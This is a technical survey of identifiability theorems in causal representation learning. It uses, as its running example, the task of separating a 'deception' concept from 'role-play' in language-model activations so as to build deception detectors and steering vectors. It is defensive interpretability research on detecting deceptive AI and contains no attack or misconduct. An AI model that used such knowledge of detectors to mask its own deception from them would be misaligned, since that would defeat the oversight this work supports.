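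This works only if each filter depends only on its own concepts. If the people selecting the texts partly mistake role-play for deception, and so filter on c₁ + 0.5c₂, the theorem still applies and recovers c₁ + 0.5c₂. The densities would fit perfectly, so the mistake couldn't be detected from them. Whether deception datasets come close to meeting this condition is a separate question.

Rajendran and colleagues need two assumptions about the diversity of the filters. One is easiest to see in an example with σ = 1. The first dataset filters for deception at level 2, the second for role-play at level 1, and the third for both, at levels 1 and 3. Up to constants, the three log-density ratios are

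g₁ = 2c₁ − c₁²/2,

g₂ = c₂ − c₂²/2,

g₃ = c₁ + 3c₂ − c₁²/2 − c₂²/2.

The combination g₁ + g₂ − g₃ equals c₁ − 2c₂, so the squares cancel but a multiple of each concept remains. In general, let M be the matrix with entry 1/σ² where dataset e filters on concept i and 0 elsewhere, and let B be the same matrix with b/σ² in place of 1/σ². The assumption is that M has rank n and that some vector v satisfies vᵀM = 0 while every entry of vᵀB is nonzero. If the third dataset had used levels 2 and 1, g₃ would equal g₁ + g₂ and the assumption would fail.

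The other assumption is that, for every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not the second. It fails if every dataset that filters on deception also filters on role-play.

Under these conditions, the data determine the value of every filtered concept on every text, up to order, scale and offset. The first assumption requires at least n + 1 concept datasets plus the base, or n + 2 in total. That number is typically enough, because the assumption holds with probability one if every n rows of M are linearly independent and the filter levels are independent draws from a continuous distribution. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which dataset filters on which concept.

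### Why n + 2 datasets can be enough

The iVAE argument also applies to filtered data. It requires the combined matrix (M, B) to have rank 2n, and therefore 2n + 1 datasets including the base. For five concepts, that is 11 datasets instead of 7.

The proof is shorter with the longer list of datasets. Suppose two models fit the data, one with the true concepts cⱼ and the other with concepts c̃ᵢ. With rank 2n, one weighted sum of the log-density ratios isolates c̃ᵢ, and another isolates c̃ᵢ². The log-density ratios contain only first powers and squares of the true concepts, with no products such as c₁c₂, so the same is true of both sums. If c̃ᵢ contained a square, c̃ᵢ² would contain a fourth power, so c̃ᵢ must be linear. If c̃ᵢ were a blend such as c₁ + c₂, its square would contain the product 2c₁c₂, so c̃ᵢ must depend on a single true concept.

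With n + 2 datasets there are too few equations to isolate each concept and its square, so Rajendran and colleagues first look at where the ratio p_e/p is highest. It peaks at texts that match the filter exactly, such as all texts with c₁ = 2. In a latent space with d dimensions, these texts form a set with d − 1 dimensions, or d − 2 if the dataset filters on two concepts. To test whether two datasets filter on the same concept, they multiply the two ratios and check whether the product peaks on a set with d − 1 dimensions instead of d − 2. Repeating this for every group of datasets determines M up to the order of the concepts. Comparing the heights of the ratios along these sets then gives the differences between filter levels. Finally, differentiating the ratios gives equations that hold only if the two models agree on every concept, up to the permitted changes.

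This saving requires the filter for a given concept to have the same noise variance in every dataset, whereas the 2n + 1 version allows the variance to differ between datasets.

Neither version of the theorem identifies a unique steering vector. The theorem fixes the values wᵢ·z, which measure the concepts. If n is smaller than the dimension of z, many vectors raise c₁ by one unit without changing the other filtered concepts, and these vectors can affect unfiltered concepts quite differently.

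### The synthetic and language-model experiments

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts in latent spaces of three to eight dimensions. They trained a network to distinguish each concept dataset from the base, and gave its last layer the quadratic form of the log-density ratio. Averaged over five random seeds, the R² between recovered and true concept values was between 0.94 and 0.99. With two concepts, the MCC was 0.98 for linear mixing and 0.96 for nonlinear mixing. It was lower with three or four concepts, between 0.86 and 0.92. With three concepts and linear mixing, the R² was 0.99 but the MCC was only 0.86, which suggests that the network had captured the right information but had not fully separated the concepts.

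Their language-model experiment instead builds on Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method by Li and colleagues that adds steering vectors to some of a model's attention heads to make its answers more truthful. The usual vector is the difference of means between true and false answers to the same questions. Rajendran and colleagues used a steering matrix to give more weight to training questions that resembled the one at hand. They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

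| Intervention | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (unsupervised) | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean shift | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The last two columns show how much the intervention disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Steering matrices beat the mean shift by 0.7 percentage points, or about six questions, but disturbed these predictions more.

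Even a large gain would not have tested the theorem. The experiment assumed that LLaMA represents truth linearly, and used true and false answers to the same questions rather than a base dataset and filtered versions of it. It also had no known truth variable to compare with the recovered one. Accuracy could rise because the intervention changed truthfulness, or because it changed something else that favours the correct option on this benchmark.

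Rajendran and colleagues describe their explanation of steering as heuristic and make no formal claims for it. They assume that true and false answers differ only in truth, and that other differences between activations average out over many varied questions. But a difference that correlates with the label, such as greater caution in the true answers, would remain in the mean.

### Later extensions

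Both iVAE and the filter model assume particular shapes for the distributions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely instead on which concepts each class of data involves. In their example, sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Their first theorem is that, for any two classes, a learner can separate the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts of the other. The theorem requires that the learner choose a model with no more links between classes and concepts than the true one has, and that the data vary enough to reveal those links.

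In the running example, comparing role-played lies with role-played truths would separate deception from role-play, because only deception is unique to the lies. Comparing role-played lies with plain honest answers would not, because deception and role-play would both be unique to the lies.

Zheng and colleagues require, for recovering every class-dependent concept separately, that each concept occur in some class and be absent from a group of other classes that together involve all the remaining concepts. For two concepts, a class of plain lies and a class of role-played truths would be enough. If only some concepts meet this condition, the pairwise theorem still applies to whatever the available classes distinguish, whereas the earlier theorems guarantee nothing once an assumption fails. But the concepts must be independent given the class, as in iVAE. The proof also takes derivatives with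 respect to the class variables, which fits graded membership better than yes-or-no labels.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, found that many of the earlier proofs share one object. In their framework, an observed attribute a (such as a dataset index) selects a setting, the setting determines the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts generate the data. The shared object is the log-density ratio

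log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

which they call the attribute potential. If two models fit the same data, some transformation of the concepts turns one model into the other and preserves all the observed potentials. Proving identifiability then means showing that only harmless transformations can do this.

The framework also covers attributes missing from the data. Two models that agree on the observed datasets will agree on a new one exactly when the same transformation also preserves the new potential. For instance, suppose that an instruction to lie and an instruction to role-play each add a fixed potential and do not interact. Then datasets with neither instruction, only the first, and only the second determine the distribution of texts under both. If the instructions interact, these three datasets do not determine that distribution.

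All of these theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, estimates how many samples generalized contrastive learning needs to reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ. Up to a constant, the number is

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of latent variables and Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes their distribution. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Halving Δ doubles the requirement, so datasets that barely differ in the relevant way are expensive even when they satisfy the identifiability conditions.

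Jiang's simulations closely matched the predicted dependence on d and Δ, but not the dependence on the error. In theory, the error should fall as the inverse square root of the number of samples, an exponent of −0.5. Across 15 configurations, the first negative exponent Jiang obtained was −0.0014. With that exponent, a hundred times more data would reduce the error by less than 1%. Jiang attributes the gap to the difficulty of optimizing neural networks in a limited number of steps. If so, the formula gives the amount of data an ideal learner would need, and ordinary training may fail to recover the concepts even with far more data.

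## Theorems that use interventions and counterfactual pairs

Most of the theorems based on auxiliary variables assume that the latent variables are independent within each dataset. But concepts often influence one another. If speakers sometimes adopt a persona to help them deceive, deception and role-play will be correlated in every dataset where speakers choose for themselves whether to do either. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror, which are different objects but often appear together in images. The paper proposes treating variables as distinct if one can intervene on each separately, whether or not they are independent.

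A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no chain of arrows returns to its start. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are all its direct and indirect causes. Each variable is a function of its parents and an independent noise term. For the running example, take

c₂ = 0.8c₁ + ε,

where deception, c₁, has variance 1 and ε has variance 0.36. Role-play, c₂, then also has variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8.

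A method that looks for independent variables can find a pair here, but not the right one. Since c₁ and ε are independent, it can rewrite the activation a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ as

(a₁ + 0.8a₂)c₁ + a₂ε.

It then reads deception correctly but returns ε = c₂ − 0.8c₁ instead of role-play. It also assigns deception the steering vector a₁ + 0.8a₂, which includes the role-play that deception causes. More datasets don't help if they differ only in the variances of c₁ and ε, because these two variables satisfy every assumption of iVAE. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this a spurious ICA solution.

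Squires and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the variable random, and a do-intervention sets the variable to a fixed value. The researcher sees only the resulting data, which come from the same mixing function as the baseline dataset.

### What soft and perfect interventions reveal

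In the example, with Gaussian variables, the log density of the baseline data is

−½c₁² − ½(c₂ − 0.8c₁)²/0.36 + constant.

The precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) holds the coefficients of the squares and products in this expression:

Θ₀ = [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]].

Suppose that a soft intervention doubles the variance of ε to 0.72 and changes nothing else. Only the second term of the log density changes, so

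Θ₁ − Θ₀ = −1.39vvᵀ, where v = (−0.8, 1).

The change lies entirely along v, and the inner product of v with (c₁, c₂) is c₂ − 0.8c₁. Comparing the datasets therefore reveals the noise term, not role-play. Another intervention, on the variance of c₁, would change the precision matrix along (1, 0) and reveal deception. But c₁ and c₂ − 0.8c₁ are independent in all three datasets, so a model with no arrow between them fits as well as the true one. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that any causal graph fits the data if all the interventions change only the noise of variables that have parents.

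Suppose that a perfect intervention makes c₂ independent of c₁. The covariance between c₁ and a combination αc₁ + βc₂ is α + 0.8β in the baseline data, but only α after the intervention. The combination that is independent of c₁ is therefore c₂ − 0.8c₁ in the baseline data and c₂ itself after the intervention. A learner who has already found c₁ can then find c₂ by looking for the combination that is independent of c₁ in the new dataset.

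The learner has to know that the intervention was perfect, meaning that it removed the link from c₁ to c₂ entirely. If the intervention was soft and only weakened the link from 0.8 to 0.3, the same procedure would return c₂ − 0.3c₁ instead of c₂. That answer would fit both datasets, with a link of 0.5 before the intervention and none after it. Assigning personas by coin flip would be a perfect intervention if speakers always complied, but a soft one if speakers who meant to deceive complied more often.

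A soft intervention that changes the link reveals which way the arrow points, since no single combination is independent of c₁ in both datasets, but it leaves role-play mixed with an unknown multiple of deception. Deception has no ancestors in this graph, so the learner can still isolate it using an intervention on deception. The direction of the arrow therefore matters for a deception probe. In von Klinski and colleagues' role-play experiment, the role came first and the false answers followed from it. With the arrow in that direction, soft interventions would leave deception mixed with role-play.

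### One intervention per variable

Squires and colleagues prove the general result for linear mixing and linear influences. An intervention on one variable changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank one if the variable has no parents, and of rank two otherwise. Their algorithm first uses the rank-one changes to find the variables without parents. It then projects out the directions it has found, so that variables whose parents are all known produce rank-one changes, and repeats the process. This gives the ancestor order. If the interventions are perfect, a further step determines the graph and each latent variable up to order and scale. The algorithm would fail with interventions that change only the noise, because they produce a rank-one change even when the target has parents.

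In the worst case, the learner needs an intervention on every latent variable, including the ones nobody wants to study. With an intervention on deception alone, c₁ and c₂ − 0.8c₁ stay independent in both datasets, so the learner can't rule out the spurious solution. The theorem also assumes that there are no more latent variables than observed dimensions, whereas Joshi and colleagues expect activations to hold more concepts than they have dimensions.

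Buchholz and colleagues extend the result to any injective, differentiable mixing function if the latent variables are Gaussian and influence one another linearly. Covariances of the data are no longer informative, so the proof uses log-density ratios, in which the effect of the mixing function cancels as it does in iVAE. Each ratio is a quadratic function of the latent variables, and the shapes of the surfaces on which it is constant determine those variables up to a linear map. The argument for linear mixing then applies. One perfect intervention per variable again recovers the variables up to order and scale, while soft interventions that are not noise-only give the ancestor order.

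Buchholz and colleagues also trained networks to tell each intervention dataset from the baseline. In a test with five latent variables, 100 observed dimensions, nonlinear mixing and interventions that shifted the mean of their target, the MCC was 0.99, against 0.59 for a variational autoencoder. In another test, with linear mixing and interventions that changed the variance but not the mean, the same kind of network scored only 0.05, while a version restricted to linear functions scored 0.90. The theorem covers both tests. They attribute the low score to a loss function whose best solution is hard to find without mean shifts.

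*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about the distribution or graph of the latent variables, but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. If the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, the learned variables must be linear functions of the true ones, plus constants. As in the proof for filtered datasets, if a learned variable were a nonlinear function of the true ones, the decoder's output would contain terms of too high a degree.

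A do-intervention then isolates its target. Suppose role-play (c₂) is fixed at one level in the new dataset, and the learner requires a variable ĉ = αc₁ + βc₂ + γ to be constant there. Since c₁ still varies, α must be zero, so ĉ depends on role-play alone. Ahuja and colleagues point out that selecting data can have the same effect as intervening, such as picking out all the images with a certain background colour. In principle, a researcher could collect texts with exactly the same level of role-play instead of controlling how speakers behave.

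Perfect interventions also change the support of the latent variables, meaning the set of values they can take together. Suppose that extreme role-play occurs only alongside strong deception in the baseline data. After a perfect intervention on role-play, every level of it can occur with every level of deception, so the possible pairs of values fill a rectangle. If the learner replaces c₂ with c₁ + c₂, they fill a slanted parallelogram instead. The rectangle depends only on which combinations occur, not how often, so this approach tolerates correlation. In general, perfect interventions guarantee that each intervened variable mixes with at most a few others. The guarantee extends to soft interventions that make the target's support independent of its ancestors.

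### Unrestricted mixing and nonlinear influences

von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither the mixing function nor the influences, beyond smoothness and invertibility of the mixing. For two latent variables, they prove that baseline data and one perfect intervention on each variable determine the graph, and each variable up to an invertible function. They add a genericity condition, which excludes coincidences where the distributions before and after the intervention are tuned to each other. With more variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each.

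The second intervention helps because it removes the parents from the comparison. Suppose that one perfect intervention gives role-play a variance of 1 and another gives it a variance of 4. The log-density ratio between these two datasets is

−0.375c₂² + constant.

Neither deception nor the mixing function appears in the ratio. If the learner compares the first intervention with the baseline instead, the ratio is −½c₂² + (c₂ − 0.8c₁)²/0.72 plus a constant, so it depends on both concepts.

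*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into an algorithm. The score is the gradient of the latent variables' log density. The scores under two perfect interventions on the same variable differ only in that variable's coordinate. The scores under a soft intervention and the baseline can also differ in the coordinates of the variable's parents. The algorithm searches for a representation in which these score differences involve as few variables as possible.

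Their theorem for unrestricted mixing also uses two perfect interventions per variable, but the learner does not have to know which datasets share a target. For more than two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the learner does know this. The assumption is substantial, because *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names.

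### Changing several concepts at once

An instruction to lie in character changes both deception and role-play, so it violates the assumption of a single target. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows several unknown targets when the mixing is linear. It describes each dataset by a list of ones and zeros that marks its targets, and requires as many linearly independent lists as there are latent variables. For two concepts, a dataset of plain lies, (1, 0), and a dataset of lies in character, (1, 1), would satisfy this. If their log-density ratios to the baseline are r₁ and r₁ + r₂, subtracting the first from the second gives r₂, the change in role-play. But the theorem assumes that an intervention on a given concept has the same effect in every dataset that targets it. If people lie differently in character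 than out of it, the result also includes the difference between the two kinds of lying.

Ng and colleagues allow a nonlinear mixing function and soft interventions with several unknown targets. They assume that each latent variable is a smooth function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Suppose c₂ = f(c₁) + ε. The second derivative of the log density with respect to c₂ is constant, because c₂ appears only in a squared term. The second derivative with respect to c₁ depends on c₂ unless f is linear. Third derivatives therefore identify the last variable in the causal order, and repeating the argument gives the whole graph.

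Even two linked variables require eight datasets, which must differ enough in their first, second and third derivatives. The linear Gaussian example cannot meet this condition with any number of datasets, because all its third derivatives are zero.

The result also allows a variable to remain mixed with any parent that is also a parent of all its children. In the graph with a single arrow from deception to role-play, role-play has no children, so it may remain mixed with deception, while deception is free of role-play. Adding a third variable that is a child of role-play but not of deception would separate role-play from deception.

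*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of datasets needed from proportional to the number of latent variables to proportional to its logarithm. It assumes that mixing and influences are linear and that each intervention sets all its targets to zero. If role-play (c₂) is set to zero in one dataset, all variation in h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ lies along a₁. With more concepts, each dataset gives the space spanned by the directions of the concepts not set to zero, and intersecting the right spaces leaves the direction of a single concept.

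For every two concepts, some dataset must silence the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen interventional datasets are enough for 1,000 concepts, because there are 1,716 ways to choose six of the thirteen, so each concept can be silenced in a different set of six. The average dataset would then have to silence about 460 concepts at once. It is hard to see how anyone could produce such texts, so using fewer datasets requires much stronger control over each one.

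Lee and colleagues also bound the error in a mixing matrix estimated from finite data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound falls as the inverse square root of the sample size. They cite an earlier bound for single-target interventions that falls only as the inverse fourth root, so halving it would take 16 times as much data.

| Result | Mixing | Influences | Interventions required | What the data determine |
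|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One do-intervention per variable | Each variable, up to order, shift and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Graph; each variable, up to order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable, not noise-only | Ancestor order |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Unrestricted | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable | Graph; each variable, up to order and scale |
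| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Unrestricted | Any | One perfect per variable | Graph; each variable, up to order and an invertible function |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Unrestricted | Any | Two perfect per variable, known pairing | Same |
| Varici and colleagues, single targets | Unrestricted | Any | Two perfect per variable, unknown pairing | Same |
| Varici and colleagues, single targets | Linear | Any | One soft per variable | Each variable, mixed with its ancestors |
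| Varici and colleagues, several targets | Linear | Additive noise | Perfect, with n independent target lists | Each variable, up to order and scale |
| Ng and colleagues | Unrestricted | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Soft or perfect; eight datasets for two linked variables | Graph; each variable, mixed with some parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | About log n, each setting its targets to zero | Graph; each variable, up to order and scale |

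"Unrestricted" mixing is still smooth and invertible, n is the number of latent variables, and most rows also require baseline data.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair shows how an intervention changes a single text, whereas separate datasets show only how it changes the distribution of texts. The two versions in a pair have the same noise terms and differ only in the intervention's target and whatever the target influences. Locatello and colleagues (2020) and Brehmer and colleagues (2022) studied data of this kind. As Ahuja and colleagues summarize it, Brehmer and colleagues' theorem allows any smooth invertible mixing function and recovers the variables up to their order and an invertible function of each.

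Pairs can be informative even when the same texts, treated as separate datasets, are not. Suppose that deception and role-play are independent standard Gaussians, and that the second version of each text keeps the same level of deception but has a new level of role-play, drawn at random from the same distribution. The two sets of texts then have identical distributions, so a learner gains nothing by comparing them without the pairing. But between the two versions in a pair, deception has a correlation of 1 and role-play has a correlation of 0. A variable rotated by 45 degrees, which mixes the two equally, has a correlation of 0.5, so the learner can reject it as a representation of deception. More generally, any function of the text that never changes within a pair can depend only on deception, whatever the mixing function is.

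Pairs also give the steering vector directly. If only deception changes, by an amount δ, the difference between the two activations is δa₁, even if deception and role-play are strongly correlated across texts. But if role-play also changes in response, by 0.8δ, the difference is δ(a₁ + 0.8a₂), and c₂ − 0.8c₁ stays fixed. An editor who inserts a lie but preserves the persona therefore produces a different kind of pair from a speaker who decides to lie and adapts everything else.

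Counterfactual pairs are hard to obtain. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard them as harder to get than separate datasets, and Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in fields such as biology. Text is easier to edit than a cell, but changing a true answer to a false one may also change its length or confidence. Pairs in which several unknown concepts change require further assumptions about sparsity.

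### Whether identified variables support valid interventions

Even a correctly identified model may fail to predict what an action will do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with two Gaussian variables, A and B, which have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. A could stand for deception and B for role-play, with an arrow from A to B. One action raises the mean of A by 1, which raises the mean of B by 0.5. Another gives B a mean of 1 and makes it independent of A. Each action is a perfect intervention on a single variable, so if the mixing is linear, Squires and colleagues' theorem identifies A and B.

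A third action, absent from the training data, raises the means of both A and B by 1 and leaves their correlation at 0.5. It has the same effect on A as the first action, so the model wrongly predicts a mean of 0.5 for B.

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a causal model needs a separate rule for which real actions count as which interventions. Without one, someone could say the third action was not an intervention on A because it also changed B. They object that if an action counts as an intervention on A only when the outcome matches the model's prediction, every model that fits the baseline data passes every test. Under one such rule, identification up to order and invertible functions is enough for valid predictions if every possible action changes only one variable. The training datasets cannot establish that assumption, because it covers all future actions.

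The objection is more serious for changing a model than for reading its representations. A detector that recovers A would still measure deception correctly after the third action, because the mixing function has not changed. Predicting the effect of training is harder. Jørgensen and colleagues note that developers might try to increase a model's honesty through human feedback or through constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. There is no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention, or what else each may change.

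Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for interventions on a network's neurons, where it is clear which quantities the intervention changes. But a precise edit to an activation may not be a precise intervention on a concept, as with the contaminated steering vector a₁ + 0.8a₂. The theorems above concern changes to the process behind the text, such as a speaker's intentions, which reach the activation through the same mixing function as before. An edit bypasses that function and can produce an activation that no text would produce, so a collection of edited activations does not count as another intervention dataset.

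## Theorems that assume sparse influences or sparse changes

The theorems about interventions rely on some knowledge of how the data was generated, for example that each dataset results from changing a single variable. Other theorems assume instead that the true model is simple. The learner picks the model with the fewest connections or the fewest changes among those that fit the data, and the theorems give the conditions under which this must be the true model.

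Researchers use the word "sparse" for several assumptions of this kind. Under structural sparsity, each latent variable influences only some of the observed variables. Under mechanism sparsity, each action or past state influences only some of the latent variables. Under sparse shifts, only some of the latent variables differ between the two texts in a pair. (An ordinary SAE relies on something else again, that few features are active on any one text, and its dictionary is unique under different conditions.)

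### Latent variables that influence few observed variables

In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) return to the hardest setting, with independent latent variables, a smooth invertible mixing function and one dataset without labels. They assume that, for any two latent variables, each influences some observed variable that the other does not. If the learner picks a model in which latent variables have no more influences on observed variables than in the true one, it recovers the latent variables up to their order and an invertible function of each.

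To see why a mixture needs more edges, suppose that deception influences a text's word choice and hedging, while role-play influences its word choice and dialect. The true model has four edges. Changing a learned variable that mixes the two concepts changes both of them, so it normally has edges to all three observed variables. A model with one mixed variable therefore has five edges, and a model with two usually has five or six. (The example has more observed variables than latent ones. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, later extended the theorem to this case.)

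Now suppose that deception influences only word choice. Everything it influences, role-play influences too, so the condition fails. If the concepts are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and

dialect = c₂ and word choice = c₁ + c₂,

the true model has three edges. But word choice is also √2 times the rotated variable (c₁ + c₂)/√2, so a model that uses the 45-degree rotation has three edges as well. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves that this is a general problem when a learner has only covariances and sparsity to go on: any two latent variables must differ in more than one of the observed variables they influence. Here they differ only in dialect.

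The graphical condition is also not enough on its own, because influences can cancel. With three Gaussian sources and observations s₁ + s₂, s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃, the condition holds and the true model has six edges. A triangular model, whose variables influence three, two and one of the observations, also has six edges and fits the same covariances. The nonlinear theorem excludes this case because it requires the strengths of the influences to vary enough between data points, and under linear mixing they are constant.

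Zheng and colleagues themselves give examples where the sparsity assumption fails. If several microphones stand close together in a crowded part of a safari park, each records almost every animal. Sparsity can fail in simple physical systems too, since many rays of sunlight act on each shadow in almost the same way. Text seems more like the crowded microphones, at least for these two concepts, because a persona can affect a whole answer, including every sentence that a lie affects.

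In the original theorem, if one latent variable violates the condition, the guarantee fails for all of them. Zheng and Zhang relax this requirement using an auxiliary variable. Their result allows some latent variables to depend on one another and recovers these together as a block. The independent ones that meet the sparsity condition can still be recovered individually. If deception and role-play were correlated, they would be in the same block, so this result would not separate them.

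### Actions that influence few latent variables

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that the influences on the latent variables are sparse, rather than the latent variables' influences on the observations. The data are a series of observations and known actions, such as a video of a robot, a tree and a ball in which the controller moves only the robot. The action can also be the index of a dataset, in which case the latent variables it influences are the unknown targets of an intervention.

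This assumption can resolve the linear ambiguity that the iVAE results leave when Gaussian concepts change only in their means. Suppose that an instruction to lie raises the mean of deception by 1, and an instruction to adopt a persona raises the mean of role-play by 1. The true model has two edges from instructions to concepts. Any model that mixes the concepts by rotation has four, because each instruction then changes both learned variables. Choosing the model with the fewest edges removes the ambiguity.

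In general, the graphical condition is that each latent variable must be the only target shared by some group of actions. Three actions can therefore separate three latent variables even if each action has two targets, provided that no two actions share the same pair of targets. Edges between past and present latent variables can also help to single out a variable. An action with several targets must affect them in enough different ways, or the influences can cancel as before.

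Suppose one instruction is to lie and another is to lie in character. Both influence deception, but only the second influences role-play, so no group of instructions has role-play as its only common target. If the second instruction always raises the means of both concepts by 1, it changes their sum but not their difference. A 45-degree rotation, which replaces the two concepts with their sum and difference, then has three edges from instructions to coordinates, the same number as the true representation.

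An extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), describes how much a learner can still recover when the graphical condition fails. A learned variable for one concept can include a second concept only if every action that influences the first also influences the second. If the instruction to lie in character changed role-play and deception in varying proportions, the learned role-play variable could still include deception, but the learned deception variable would not include role-play, which would be enough for a deception detector.

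Sparsity can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a conversation involves two concepts, and the value of each at every turn is 0.5 times its own previous value, plus 0.3 times the other's previous value, plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. The true model has four edges from the past to the present. But the sum of the concepts depends only on its own previous value (times 0.8) plus noise, and their difference only on its own previous value (times 0.2) plus noise, so a model built on the sum and the difference has only two edges. Lachapelle and colleagues give a similar example, in which the concepts influence one another densely and a rotation makes the dependence on the past look simple.

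They also assume that latent variables do not influence one another within a time step. They consider this reasonable if the steps are short, since causes take time to act, but accept that slow sampling can make it false. If each time step is a whole message, a speaker who adopts a persona to deceive would violate the assumption.

In simulations with ten latent variables, Lachapelle and colleagues found that encouraging sparse graphs by the right amount raised the MCC. Most of the comparison methods recovered the variables only up to a linear map. Encouraging sparsity also helped, though less, on most of the datasets that violated an assumption, which suggests that some of the conditions are stricter than necessary.

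### Sparse shift autoencoders

Mechanism sparsity limits the number of arrows, but every latent variable may change at every step. Joshi and colleagues instead use pairs in which some concepts stay fixed. Their method, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), doesn't need pairs that differ in only one concept, which are hard to construct. Several concepts can change within a pair, and the researcher doesn't have to know which ones.

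Let S be the set of concepts that change in a given pair, and let V be the set of all concepts that change in at least one pair. If activations are linear in the concepts, the difference between the two activations is

δz = Aδc = A_V δc_V,

where δc is the change in the concepts, δc_V is the part of it that concerns the concepts in V, and A_V contains only those concepts' vectors. Everything outside V cancels, so only the varying concepts have to fit into the activation's dimensions.

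An SSAE has a linear encoder, which turns δz into one number per varying concept, and a linear decoder, which turns those numbers back into δz. (Both also have constant offsets.) Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries below a limit β. The theory makes four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The vectors of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
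3. The concept shifts span all |V| dimensions. For two concepts, this fails if the shifts always keep the same proportion.
4. The shifts are diverse enough. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the second but not the first. Also, among the pairs that change a given set of concepts, the sizes of the changes have a continuous joint distribution.

The first three assumptions give linear identifiability, even without the limit on nonzero entries. If the encoder and decoder are matrices R and Q, perfect reconstruction on shifts that span every direction requires QRA_V = A_V. Since A_V loses no information, the square matrix RA_V must be invertible, with inverse L, so Q = A_V L. Each column of the decoder may therefore combine the vectors of several concepts.

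If the fourth assumption also holds and β is set to the true average number of changing concepts, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts, so each column of the decoder is a steering vector for a single concept.

### Counting the changes

Suppose a third of the pairs change only deception, a third change only role-play, and a third change both. The table gives the number of nonzero entries under three choices of coordinates, all of which reconstruct the activations perfectly.

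| What changes | True: c₁, c₂ | One mixed: c₁ + c₂, c₂ | Both mixed: c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Role-play only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |

With β = 1.33, the learner has to choose the true coordinates. But if deception and role-play always change together, as they do when honest answers are paired with role-played lies, only the third row applies. Every choice of coordinates then scores 2, so sparsity can't distinguish the true coordinates from the others.

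The general proof matches each learned coordinate with a different true concept that it contains, which is possible because L is invertible. When that concept changes, so does the coordinate, apart from coincidences that the continuity condition excludes. The learned coordinates therefore have at least as many nonzero entries as the true ones in every pair. For the average counts to be equal, each coordinate must stay at zero whenever its matched concept does. A deception coordinate that contained some role-play would break this rule in any pair where only role-play changes, and Assumption 4 guarantees that such pairs exist.

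The case where they are missing is instructive. Suppose that half the pairs change only deception and the other half change both concepts. The true coordinates now average 1.5, and so do c₁ + c₂ and c₂. In the mixed coordinates, the activation shift is

a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ = a₁(δ₁ + δ₂) + (a₂ − a₁)δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in deception and role-play. The decoder's vector for the mixed coordinate is still a₁, so steering along it would change only deception. But the coordinate itself rises with role-play, so it would make a bad detector. Fixing the detector takes pairs that change role-play and leave deception alone, such as honest answers with and without a persona.

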